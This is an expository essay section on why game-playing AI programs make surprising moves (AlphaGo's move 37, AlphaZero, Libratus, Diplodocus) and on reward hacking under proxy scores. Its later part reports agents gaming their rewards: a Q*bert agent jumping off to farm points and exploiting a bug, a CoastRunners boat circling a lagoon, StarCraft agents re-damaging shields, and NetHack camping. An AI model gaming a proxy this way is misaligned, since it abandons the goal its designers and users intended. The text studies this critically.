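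A short horizon can make an agent take more risk. In the textbook's grid, an agent at (3,1) with 100 moves left has time to take the safe route, so it goes left. With three moves left, the safe route is too long, and the agent has to go up, past the losing exit, to have any chance of winning.

A good estimate of continuation values can make up for short lookahead. If the values are correct, each one already includes everything that follows, so the agent needs to look only one move ahead. This is why a chess program can give up a piece for an attack it hasn't searched to the end, if it rates the position where its search stops highly enough.

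### Why people don't think of the move

A person may value the hazard differently from the agent. Suppose it also takes a life, which the agent's objective leaves out and the person counts as 4 points. At a discount of 0.9, the hazard's total for the person falls from 13 to 9, below the safe step's 10. If lives matter in this game, the person is right and the agent has made a bad-weird move. But if the next screen restores the life, the person has rejected a good sacrifice out of habit.

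Perhaps more often, the person never assigns the hazard a penalty. On Arbital, a site that explained mathematics and AI alignment, Yudkowsky's *Missing the weird alternative* asks why people who propose an objective for an AI overlook strange ways of scoring well on it. In its main example, somebody suggests that an AI should produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy, but covering everything in tiny molecular smiley faces would produce far more smiles.

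Arbital first suggests that people search only among options they might want to take. For example, dynamite never occurs to someone trying to open a stuck jar. People also tend to skip options that break a familiar pattern, and hardly any everyday problem has a solution made of tiny molecular things.

People may also mispredict a maximiser because they notice that a plan helps with its objective and conclude that it will follow the plan, without showing that no other plan does better. In the hazard example, the safe step brings a total of 10, which is far better than nothing. Someone who doesn't compare it with the alternatives will predict that the agent takes it.

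In one of Arbital's cases, an agent accepts a loss now in order to gain later. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2009 that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data from its senses, and thought this would motivate it to pursue art and science. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might build devices that encrypt long strings of ones or zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random at first, so the gain in compression would be larger when the key arrived.

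Arbital calls all this psychologizing, and says the first argument may prove too much. If people could search only for outcomes they like, no chess player could look for the opponent's best reply. The article answers that people may need to make a deliberate effort to take another point of view, and that this is easier when the other side has a familiar aim, such as beating you. That seems plausible, but the article gives only examples, not experiments.

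There is better evidence that people consider few moves in the first place, and most of it comes from chess, where an average position has about 40 legal moves. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot gave players positions and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. According to *Intuition in chess*, he found that players at every level searched very selectively and that the best ones turned quickly to good moves. The Chessprogramming Wiki describes his account of the process, in which players first size up the position and then explore it, typically narrowing the choice to two moves or plans by the end of the exploration.

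Chess players narrow their options largely through learned patterns. *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996) describes how a familiar group of pieces brings to mind moves that tend to suit it, such as putting a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns). This reduces the need to look ahead. Some research suggests that experts generate a handful of options and probably play the first, a rule known as Take-The-First. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), chess players made fast choices, and weaker players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure.

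*Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* notes that critics have faulted De Groot's small sample, his statistics and his choice of participants. Players can also recover moves they first passed over. In a later experiment described in *Intuition in chess*, Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes per position, and in complex positions players at all levels tended to improve on their first idea. Some of the patterns that strong players know are themselves sacrifices, so they probably leave out unfamiliar moves more than sacrifices.

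This narrowing is not a defect. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* found, across a large set of games, that players tend to spend their time where more thought is likely to help. A crude rule can also do nearly as well as full calculation. Hahsler devised a policy for the textbook's grid that goes up until it reaches the top row, then turns right. Over 1,000 simulated games from the start, it averaged 0.70, against 0.74 for the best policy. It does terribly from the bottom right corner, where it walks straight into the losing exit, but an agent that begins at the start rarely reaches that corner.

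The people in these studies chose their own moves and didn't have to predict those of a program with a strange objective. Still, if experts narrow 40 moves to two in a game they have studied for years, it's hard to believe that people anticipate every move open to a program.

### How often such a move exists

The inequality shows when an agent will choose an available move that leaves it worse off at first. It doesn't show how often such moves are available, and the hazard example could easily mislead readers about that, because we picked the numbers to make the hazard worth taking.

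In the grid, at the standard step cost, the best policy turns away from the shortest route to the winning exit on only two of the nine ordinary squares, (2,1) and (3,1). An agent that follows this policy from the start square never reaches (3,1), where it would have made the surprising turn. It slips into (2,1) in about one game in nine, but then it just steps back to where it came from, so somebody could watch for a long time without seeing anything odd.

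A program that considers more moves is also more likely to find one that gives something up now but does better by the program's objective in the end. Suppose each legal move has a 1% chance of being such a move, independently of the others. A program that scores all 40 moves in a position will find at least one in about a third of positions, while a person who considers two moves will find one in about 2%. Real moves aren't independent, and nobody has measured the 1%, but the example shows how a program could seem to have many strange ideas in a game where such moves are individually rare.

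Arbital gives a reason to expect more of these moves when a program has very many options. If an objective doesn't fix some quantity, such as the size of a smiley face, the highest score tends to lie at an extreme value of that quantity, where a person wouldn't look. But this argument assumes that the program can reach that maximum. An agent on the grid has only four moves, and a person could have pointed to any place they lead.

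## Why do strong programs play moves that experts first take for mistakes?

Programs that play Go, chess, poker or Diplomacy have far more moves to choose from than an agent on the textbook's grid. Their objective is usually the result of the game, which is also what human players care about, so the gap between objective and intention that helped send Mario into a pit is small or absent. Even so, four of these programs became known for moves that experts first considered blunders, or at least reckless, and later admired or copied.

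### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. A shoulder hit that far from the edge lets the opponent take solid territory along the side, in return for influence over the centre, which is much harder to count than territory.

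*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects first-hand stories of surprising AI behaviour, including two about this move. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalled that Go players wondered whether the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office, remembered that the colleague explaining the game briefly stopped talking. They spent the next hour or two guessing at the plan behind the move.

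Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37, in the second game against Lee Sedol, at 1 in 10,000. The figure presumably comes from the network DeepMind trained to predict human moves. Nobody can check it by counting how often people play the move, because the position had come up only once. But people do find such moves. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost.

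A program that only imitated people would almost never have played move 37. AlphaGo started with imitation, when DeepMind trained a network on expert games to predict the next move. This network gave the program its move prior. Self-play then adjusted a copy of the network to win games rather than predict moves accurately (Silver, 2016). Another network learned to predict the winner from any position, which provides the continuation value.

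AlphaGo combines these networks in a lookahead called Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many short trials. letranconghung, in *Move 37*, sets out the steps. Each trial starts from the present position and follows the highest-scoring moves until it reaches a position the program hasn't examined yet. The program estimates who will win from there and updates the average for every move along the way. After tens of thousands of trials, it plays the move it has tried most often. During the trials, a move's score is roughly

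score = average value so far + c × prior × √(all trials) / (1 + trials of this move)

The second part is a bonus, scaled by c, that is larger for moves with a high prior and few trials. Suppose a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and an even position as 0, untried moves start at 0, and c is 5. After 10,000 trials, the favourite has a prior of 0.5, an average value of 0 and 7,000 trials. Its score is 5 × 0.5 × 100 / 7,001, or about 0.036. A move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 that the program has never tried scores 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05, so the program tries it.

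If that trial returns 0.2, the move's score rises to about 0.225 and the program tries it again. After a hundred trials the bonus is almost zero, and the score depends almost entirely on the move's results. The program will play the move only if it overtakes the favourite's 7,000 trials, so the search needs enough time left. If the first trial had returned −0.1, the program wouldn't have tried the move again until it had run at least 160,000 trials in all.

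So a low prior delays a move but doesn't rule it out. The program imagined in the first section, which considers only the moves people make at least one time in ten, could never have found move 37. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that the move must have had a very high value to overcome its prior. The search also involves random sampling, as Bailey points out, so the same program might not have chosen the same move on another run.

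### Did the move win the game?

Silver has said that it did. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report says the shoulder hit was "apparently" the turning point, and in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, still credits "a single creative play" with showing what AI could do. But according to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis told reporters just after the game that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, when professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. The game lasted 211 moves, so the midway point came nearly 70 moves after the shoulder hit.

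It is also hard to credit a win to a single move, because in the Bellman equation a position is worth as much as its best move. If positions are evaluated perfectly, finding that move leaves a player's chances unchanged, and they improve only when the opponent fails to play the best reply. We can still ask how much worse the next-best move would have been. If move 37 gave AlphaGo a 56% chance of winning and the best alternative gave it 55%, AlphaGo would probably have won without move 37.

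To measure the difference, somebody could have a strong program play out the rest of the game many times, half from move 37 and half from the alternative. Detecting a gap of two percentage points with any confidence would take about 10,000 games, so the one game that AlphaGo and Lee played isn't enough.

The closest thing to such a test is AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a short note on an analysis by KataGo, a later program. KataGo would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. This is good evidence that the move was sound, and mild evidence that AlphaGo's timing was slightly off. The note gives no winning chances, so we can't tell from it how much the move mattered. KataGo also learned by playing itself, as AlphaGo partly did, so the two programs might make the same mistakes.

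KataGo is strong enough for its evaluations to count as evidence. Lantz reports in *go lives* that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat it two games to one in 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth roughly an extra move at the start. The 2019 version was presumably weaker than the one Shin faced.

Other evidence suggests that AlphaGo's unusual ideas were generally sound. Silver says that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over centuries, then replaced some with its own versions, which top players now study. Lanctot cites a 2023 paper that found human play had improved since these programs appeared. If the programs' odd moves had mostly been lucky mistakes, copying them shouldn't have helped.

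### Giving up pieces in chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which came after AlphaGo, used much the same kind of search in chess. It learned its prior and its values from games against itself, with no human examples. Chess players usually count material, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Most chess programs of the time relied heavily on a similar count to evaluate positions, but AlphaZero's objective contained only the result of the game.

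AlphaZero would give up a pawn or even a piece and win no material back for many moves. In return, it got active pieces or left the enemy king little room. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, wrote in *Science* in 2018 that it preferred positions that looked risky and aggressive to him.

Suppose giving up a bishop for a pawn leaves AlphaZero two points behind in material but raises its expected result from 0.55 to 0.60, where a win is 1 and a draw is 0.5. It makes the exchange because material is not part of its objective. A program that counts material and can't search far enough to find the benefit will rate the same exchange as a mistake.

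Good estimates let AlphaZero find these sacrifices while searching far fewer positions than its rivals. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the strongest conventional program of the time, examined about 60 million.

In the 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. This is strong evidence that AlphaZero was the better program, but much weaker evidence that any one of its sacrifices was sound. A sacrifice in one of the wins might have failed if Stockfish had found a better defence, and some of the 839 draws may contain sacrifices that gained nothing. To judge a sacrifice, an analyst would have to compare it with the best quiet alternative in the same position.

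### Betting a hundred times the pot

Chess and Go players can see the whole position, but poker players can't see each other's cards. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game, each player holds two private cards and can bet any amount up to all their chips. In January 2017, four professionals who specialised in the game played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University.

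In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Brown explained that people size their bets by the pot, the money already on the table. With $100 in the pot, they might bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Strong players had long ignored such overbets because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no reason. Against Libratus, they took up to five minutes to decide whether to call, sometimes while holding the second-best hand possible.

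Why should anyone risk $10,000 to win $100? Suppose the bettor holds either the best possible hand or a worthless one, and the opponent holds something in between. If the bettor only bet with the best hands, the opponent would always fold. So the bettor mixes in some bluffs, just enough that calling and folding bring the opponent the same on average. The number of bluffs that does this depends on the size of the bet:

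bluffs per 100 best hands = 100 × bet / (pot + bet)

A player who bets $100 into a $100 pot can add 50 bluffs to every 100 best hands, while one who bets $10,000 into the same pot can add 99. Whether the opponent calls or folds, each of these bets wins the $100 pot on average, so the larger size earns $19,900 from 199 hands, compared with $15,000 from 150 for the smaller. But its results vary much more, because an opponent who calls a bluff wins $10,100.

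This also explains why overbets had a bad name. A player who bluffs too often with them loses a lot to anyone who calls, and one who never bluffs with them wins only small pots. Brown stresses that players have to overbet in the right spots and with the right balance of hands. He also took the professionals' long pauses as a sign of good play. That seems reasonable, although against a perfectly balanced bet the pause makes no difference, because calling and folding are worth the same.

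Libratus developed its strategy by playing simulated games against itself (Brown and Sandholm, 2017). For every action, it kept a running total, called regret, of how much better that action would have done than its average play, and it chose actions with high regret more often. This produced a detailed plan for the early betting in each hand and a rough one for the later betting, which it recalculated when a hand got that far. Overnight, it filled gaps in the plan that the professionals had exposed with their bet sizes.

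Libratus sized its bets by the pot, as people do. Most of the bet sizes in its original plan were simple fractions or multiples of the pot, which its designers chose largely by looking at what earlier poker programs had bet. But some of its bets were unusually large. Its method needs no human games, so nothing in it ruled out huge bets just because weak players make them.

Dharna and colleagues call Libratus a neural-network-based agent, which appears to be an error. Brown and Sandholm describe no neural network in any of its three parts and mention one only when discussing DeepStack, a rival program. Dharna and colleagues also suggest that Libratus exploited patterns in human expectations, but Brown and Sandholm write that, to a first approximation, it did not exploit its opponents. It searched for a strategy close to equilibrium, one that an opponent can't beat on average however they play.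 Likewise, the calculation above doesn't depend on which bet sizes the opponent is used to.

Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is a compulsory bet of $100. Over 120,000 hands that comes to about $1.76 million, close to the $1,766,250 in chips reported in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Between equal players, luck would produce a margin that large about twice in 10,000 such matches. That estimate treats the hands as independent, which isn't quite right because both sides adapted during the match. The margin is still convincing, especially because the professionals received a log of the program's hidden cards every evening.

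We don't know how much of the margin came from overbets. Brown and Sandholm don't mention them in their paper and didn't run a version of Libratus without them. The best evidence that the overbets were good is that professionals took them up. Brown says they were one of the main things his opponents meant to do more of, and that they have become much more popular in high-stakes games. He is describing his own program's influence, but others can easily check betting habits in public games.

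### A navy for Germany

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War. They compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. Players need each other's help to make much progress. In the version called no-press or gunboat, they can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

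Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built a program called Diplodocus for this version. Each turn it samples up to 30 likely sets of orders for every player, looks one turn ahead, and scores the results with a network trained by self-play. It then searches for a strategy that does well against plausible replies. A penalty for straying from human play affects the whole calculation, but it is very small when Diplodocus chooses its own final orders.

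Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's other Diplomacy program, Cicero, described Diplodocus's habits to Dharna and colleagues. Germany is traditionally a land power, but when Diplodocus played Germany it built fleets early and sent them to attack Scandinavia. The fleets were almost useless for defending Germany, which France could attack from the west. Zijlstra calls the opening extremely unintuitive but says it was extremely effective. Most French players left Germany alone because they didn't see a Germany with fleets as a threat.

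In another game Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland. A power can build new units only in its home centres, so Diplodocus could no longer replace its losses. Later it fought its way back in and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra says that Diplodocus often gave up areas people consider vital to seize others that were easier to hold.

He also lost to a subtler move. Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered one of his home centres in Austria, which players usually read as an act of war. It then supported his units with several orders that had no tactical use, as if offering an alliance. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack.

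Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Every game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Seven equal players would average about 14% of the points each. Over 50 games each, Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and Diplodocus-Low 26%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues say this doesn't prove that either version is better than the best humans. One human player averaged 25% over 13 games.

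They also asked three experts to judge the programs' games without knowing which program was which. One expert rated Diplodocus-Low "Exceptional", another "Very weak" and the third "Very strong". The expert who rated it very weak complained that it kept abandoning its own position for "questionable adventures" that generally failed. In one game, for example, it played England and was in Portugal while Germany held Edinburgh. That sounds much like the manoeuvre that Zijlstra found stunning.

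Each expert saw a different set of games, seven per program, so they may have seen different results of the same habit. Zijlstra remembered a game in which leaving England worked. A program can have a strong average even if the habit fails more often than it succeeds, provided the successes are large enough. Neither the average nor Zijlstra's game shows whether leaving England was the best choice that turn.

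The scoring system probably encouraged these gambles. When a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Suppose three other players survive and share the remaining centres equally. A player who finishes with 8 of the 34 centres scores 22%. A player who finishes with 12 half the time and 4 the other half also averages 8 centres, but scores 26% on average. The program is therefore right to prefer the gamble, even if it wins no more territory on average.

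One of the experts who admired Diplodocus-Low wrote that it took risks that were generally correct in a single game, but went "for broke a bit too much" for a tournament, where the scoring is different.

### Why people keep a margin

Zijlstra now copies part of Diplodocus's play. When attacked in a gunboat game, he heads for safe areas such as Scandinavia and Iberia much sooner, instead of defending his home centres to the last. He says this helped him keep pace with the program for much of one tournament. He suspects that experienced players, himself included, could raise their average by adopting its full German opening, but he won't play it. He says, "I hate the idea that I could be throwing away a game" he would otherwise have done well in.

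Dharna and colleagues take this as an example of a general difference between programs and people. Training by reward favours whatever has the highest expected return, while people deciding under risk often give extra weight to the worst outcome. People therefore keep a safety margin, which the program gives up whenever doing so raises its average return.

Suppose the all-in opening scores 50% in four games out of ten and 10% in the other six, while a cautious opening always scores 22%. The all-in opening averages 26%, so a program that maximises its average will choose it. Over 50 games, it would come out ahead about nine times in ten. But it does worse in six games out of ten, so someone who tries it three or four times may well give it up. Zijlstra says that experience trains players out of this kind of commitment, which is what we'd expect if they learn from a modest number of games and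 remember the disasters. A program can learn from far more games, and it counts a disaster only as the points lost.

The other three cases fit this account to varying degrees. An overbet fits well, since it puts a whole stack at risk for a small average gain. Material in chess is partly a reserve against things going wrong, and AlphaZero sacrifices it. Move 37 fits least well, because AlphaGo's objective was to win by any margin. Its expected return was therefore its chance of winning, and it had no reason to choose a riskier move over a safer one. It gave up the solid territory that people like to have because they can count it.

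A safety margin makes sense for a player who can't calculate exactly, which is why good *Pac-Man* players keep further from the ghosts than playfun did with its emulator. Rules like keeping shoulder hits low or defending your home centres also protect a player whose estimates may be badly off. The better the estimates, the less a player needs that protection. But Diplodocus had no emulator that could predict six human players, so its favourable estimate of an exposed Germany depended on a model of how people behave.

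That model could go out of date. The naval opening succeeded largely because French players didn't see it as a threat, and in an anonymous tournament they had little chance to learn who was playing Germany. If Zijlstra and other strong players adopted it, French players would presumably learn to attack at once, and the opening might lose the higher average he finds tempting.

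## Why do agents walk into hazards or farm points when the score is a proxy?

AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned from the result of the game. In many video games that isn't practical, because wins may come too rarely for a program to learn from, or the aim may be hard to write down. Researchers instead train the program on the score, which is then a proxy, like the coin counter that sent the figure into the pit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when a proxy can fail in this way and found that almost any useful one can.

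### What makes a proxy hackable

Reward hacking means raising the proxy while doing worse by the true objective. Skalse and colleagues define the possibility in terms of policies. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and it may involve chance. Two objectives are hackable if they put some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two objectives. In the coin game, the pit ranks above the gate when the score only counts coins, but below it when the score also subtracts ten coins for a death. One such reversal is enough to make the pair of objectives hackable, even though the gate ranks above the path under both.

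Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1, but the proxy leaves out the kitchen. This does no harm as long as the robot just picks a set of rooms and cleans them, because the kitchen is worth no more than the attic or the bedroom. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, and the owner would disagree. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out is worth no more in total than any single thing the proxy includes.

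Even the safe version fails once the robot can act at random. One policy cleans the attic and the kitchen every day, and the bedroom on 99 days out of 100. It averages 1.99 by the proxy and 2.99 by the owner's standard. Another policy cleans the attic and the bedroom every day but never the kitchen, and scores 2 by both standards. A robot that switches from the first policy to the second gains 0.01 by the proxy but loses 0.99 by the owner's standard.

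Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can't be avoided in general. If the agent can use any policy, an unhackable proxy must either give the same score whatever the agent does, which leaves the agent nothing to learn from, or rank all policies exactly as the true objective does, which means it doesn't simplify that objective.

The proof is easiest to follow for agents that can toss a coin at the start and then stick to one plan. An unhackable pair of objectives must share a best policy and a worst policy. Suppose another policy lies 30% of the way from worst to best by the true objective but 60% of the way by the proxy. A mixture that plays the best policy 45% of the time and the worst policy otherwise ranks above that policy under the true objective but below it under the proxy, so the pair is hackable. To avoid this, every policy must lie at the same percentage under both objectives,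 which means they rank all policies alike.

Looking only at policies that score close to the maximum doesn't seem to help, since both of the cleaning robot's policies were within 0.01 of the best proxy score. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random, does help. Skalse and colleagues claimed that such a list always allows a useful unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding a condition. If we plot each policy as a point, using how often it takes each action in each state as coordinates, the points must not all lie on one line. Otherwise any objective ranks the policies in order along the line, in reverse order or all equal, so a proxy can't differ only partly from the true objective.

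The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because it concerns only whether a reversal exists, and training may never come across it. Many reversals also involve a policy that scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true objective, and it hardly matters if the agent misses one of those. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking, and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found hacking in five. Pan and colleagues chose these proxies to study the problem, so their result doesn't estimate how often proxies in general lead to hacking.

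*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that is easier to apply to a particular agent. It compares the agent with a base policy, such as typical human behaviour, under which the proxy and the true objective are correlated. An agent is reward hacking if training on the proxy makes it do worse than the base policy on the true objective. In the coin game, the hundred human players average about 2.1 on the true objective. A program that jumps into the pit does worse than that, so it is reward hacking, but a program that takes the gate is not.

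None of the hundred people died, so the coin counter and the true objective agree perfectly in their games. A designer who checked the counter against those games would have found no fault in it, because the fault shows up only in a move that nobody made.

### Dying for points

The clearest real counterpart to the jump into the pit comes from *Q\*bert*, an Atari game in which a creature hops around a pyramid of cubes. It completes a level by changing the colour of every cube while avoiding enemies and the edge.

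Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play the game with an evolution strategy. The method makes 798 copies of a network, each with small random changes, and runs each copy through one game. It then blends the changes from the 50 highest scorers into the next network and repeats the process. Each run took ten hours on 400 processors. The researchers let each game continue after the first death to allow strategies that span several lives.

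One of the resulting agents collects some points at the start and then stops trying to complete the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns the agent a lot of points, and it repeats this over and over.

Accounts differ on whether the agent loses a life when it jumps. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, it does, but the points for the enemy are enough to earn an extra one. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand stories, write that the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life because of a known bug. Chrabaszcz and Hutter are among the collection's many co-authors, so the second account may be a correction, but it doesn't mention the first.

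If the first account is right, the jump is like the hazard worth entering, with a loss now and a larger gain shortly after. If the second is right, the jump only looks like a sacrifice, because the agent loses nothing. Under either account, the agent never runs out of lives, so it can continue until the time limit.

The loop raises the score but does nothing to complete the level. Whether that makes it a bad-weird move depends on why somebody plays *Q\*bert*. It would be pointless for a player who wants to see the later levels, but useful to one who only wants a place on the high-score table.

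Another *Q\*bert* agent found a separate bug that has nothing to do with dying. It completes the first level in a particular way, the game fails to move on to the second, the platforms blink, and the agent hops about while the score climbs to nearly a million. The trick worked in only 8 of 30 test games. These are the average scores from three training runs, each tested on 30 games, beside those from Chrabaszcz and colleagues' version of a more specialised evolution strategy from OpenAI:

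| Run | Simple evolution strategy | OpenAI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 | 12,775 |
| Middle | 16,673 | 5,075 |
| Worst | 5,137 | 4,300 |

The blinking platforms explain the first figure, since eight scores of nearly a million and 22 low ones average about that. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't say which run produced the agent that jumps off with its enemies. It may have been the middle run, because its score barely varied from game to game, as we might expect from a fixed loop, but this is a guess.

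In *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine that has to come up for air. Most of the agents evolved by the same method dived to the bottom and fired left and right, hitting an enemy now and then, until the oxygen ran out. Letting the oxygen run out served neither the real aim nor the score, since a submarine that surfaced could have kept shooting. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think the evolution strategy got stuck because diving and shooting scores much better than random play, and small changes to the network don't improve on it.

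Dying on purpose can also raise an agent's score when there is no bug to exploit and no enemy to kill in the process. *Trial without Error* (2017), a study of human intervention during training, is the usual reference for an agent that deliberately loses a life in the Atari game *Road Runner*, where a coyote chases a bird along a desert road. Some invented numbers show how this could maximise the score. An agent near the end of the first level has its current life and one spare. It can collect 1,000 points by replaying the first level, but only 300 points per life on the harder second level. If it goes on, it gets another 600 points from its two lives. If it dies first and the game sends it back to the start of the level, it gets 1,000 for the replay and 300 on the second level, for a total of 1,300.

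In this example, dying increases the agent's total score but delays its progress through the game. It increases the score only because the agent is bad at the second level. Once the agent can collect more than 1,000 points there with each life, it scores more by going on. A viewer who saw the deaths stop might conclude that the agent had started to value its lives, when it had only got better at the second level.

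### Points that grow back

A proxy can go wrong without a hazard if the agent just stays where the points are, like Mario on the ledge with the coins.

In *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but none directly for getting round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score that found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each circle to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track. On average it scored 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

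Circling can score more than finishing the race because the targets grow back. If a course has 60 targets and the agent hits three on each circle of the lagoon, it matches the total for the whole course after 20 circles. Every further circle adds more points, while finishing the race would only stop the agent from scoring.

The agent's 20% higher score therefore doesn't mean that it plays better than people do. Most people were presumably trying to win the race and picked up targets on the way. By the standard of *Correlated Proxies*, with ordinary human racing as the base policy, this is reward hacking, because a boat that never finishes does worse at racing than almost any person.

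Circling the lagoon helps the boat only by raising its score, and the fires and collisions don't seem to help at all. They probably lose the agent few points or none, so training did little or nothing to discourage them. If so, they are indifferent moves within a bad-weird one. The video looks so stupid because of them, but a boat that circled neatly would have been just as useless in the race.

Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the designers had placed the targets a little differently or the track had no lagoon. The score would still have been hackable there by Skalse and colleagues' definition, but the agent might not have found a worthwhile exploit. So a designer can use the same scoring rule in ten racing games without trouble and then have an agent exploit it in the eleventh.

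Something similar happened in a research version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where teams of agents fight small battles. The agents earned reward for damaging enemy units' health or shields, and the shields of one race, the Protoss, recharge. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to pass up the chance to finish off a Protoss unit. They let its shield recover, then shot the shield down again. To a player this would look like hesitation or mercy. It did nothing to win the battle, but it raised the agents' reward because they could keep damaging the shield as long as the unit was alive.

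Even a reward for exploring can have this flaw. Peter Whidden trained an agent on *Pokémon Red*, a long role-playing game in which the player travels between towns, catches creatures and battles with them. His first reward function rewarded the agent for every screen that looked sufficiently different from those it had already seen. This got the agent out of the starting room quickly, but once outdoors it stayed at a spot in the first town with moving water, flowers and people walking about. The animations kept combining into screens that counted as new, so staying there earned more reward than walking to the next town, although Whidden had wanted the agent to explore.

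### Camping in NetHack

*NetHack* is a dungeon game from 1987 that few people win. The player must descend about 50 levels, which the game generates afresh each time, fetch an amulet and carry it back to the surface. Death is permanent. Because wins are rare, researchers normally train agents on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and reaching deeper levels.

In NetHack, the score is a reasonable guide to how well people play. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, report that winning games average 6.98 million points. But a player can win with only 12,200, and some experts try to win with the lowest score they can as an extra challenge.

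Hambro and colleagues ran a competition in 2021 for programs that played the full game. They ranked the programs by number of wins, then by median score, then by average score. No program came close to winning, so the median decided the ranking. Many programs stayed on the top levels of the dungeon and killed the weaker monsters there.

The use of the median helps explain this. A program that stays near the surface and scores 5,000 every time has a median of 5,000. If it goes deep, dies with 1,000 in six games out of ten and reaches 50,000 in the other four, its average is 20,600 but its median is only 1,000. The competition also made programs play every kind of character, including weak ones like the Tourist, and a program could raise its median most by keeping the weak ones alive.

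At least some of the camping must have been the programmers' decision, because Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction to the top levels as intentional, and the three best entries overall were hand-written programs that learned nothing. Dharna and colleagues' explanation, that the agents learned to camp, is therefore incomplete. The programmers knew that the point of *NetHack* is to fetch the amulet, but they also knew that the organisers were offering $20,000 in prizes and would rank them by the median.

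Some programs deliberately ended their games after reaching a certain score, to avoid using up the time limit. This made sense under the competition's rules, although it looks odd in a game about going deeper.

Camping helped the score up to a point, but a character that doesn't explore runs out of food, and Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the very large number of deaths from starvation. It's harder to say whether camping harmed the real aim. A program that never leaves the top levels can't win the game, but the programs that went deeper didn't win either. If only winning counts, the campers lost nothing, and by the definition in *Correlated Proxies* they weren't hacking unless the base policy sometimes wins. If getting deeper counts as progress, they gave up quite a lot. The program that won the competition had a median score of 5,300 points, only just above a beginner's,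 but one in 20 of its games as a Valkyrie, a strong fighter, passed 30,000.

Researchers still train on the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), a study of language agents, uses the change in score as its main *NetHack* reward. Because a higher score doesn't always mean an agent is closer to winning, it also reports a separate measure of progress based on records of human games. This measure doesn't stop an agent from camping to farm points, but it lets the researchers notice when one does.

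### Agents that draw on human knowledge

The agent steering the boat in the lagoon had no information showing that people want to win races. An agent with some idea of what players want might still use such tricks, since the programmers in the *NetHack* competition had that knowledge and optimised the score anyway. Experiments with language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, have had mixed results.

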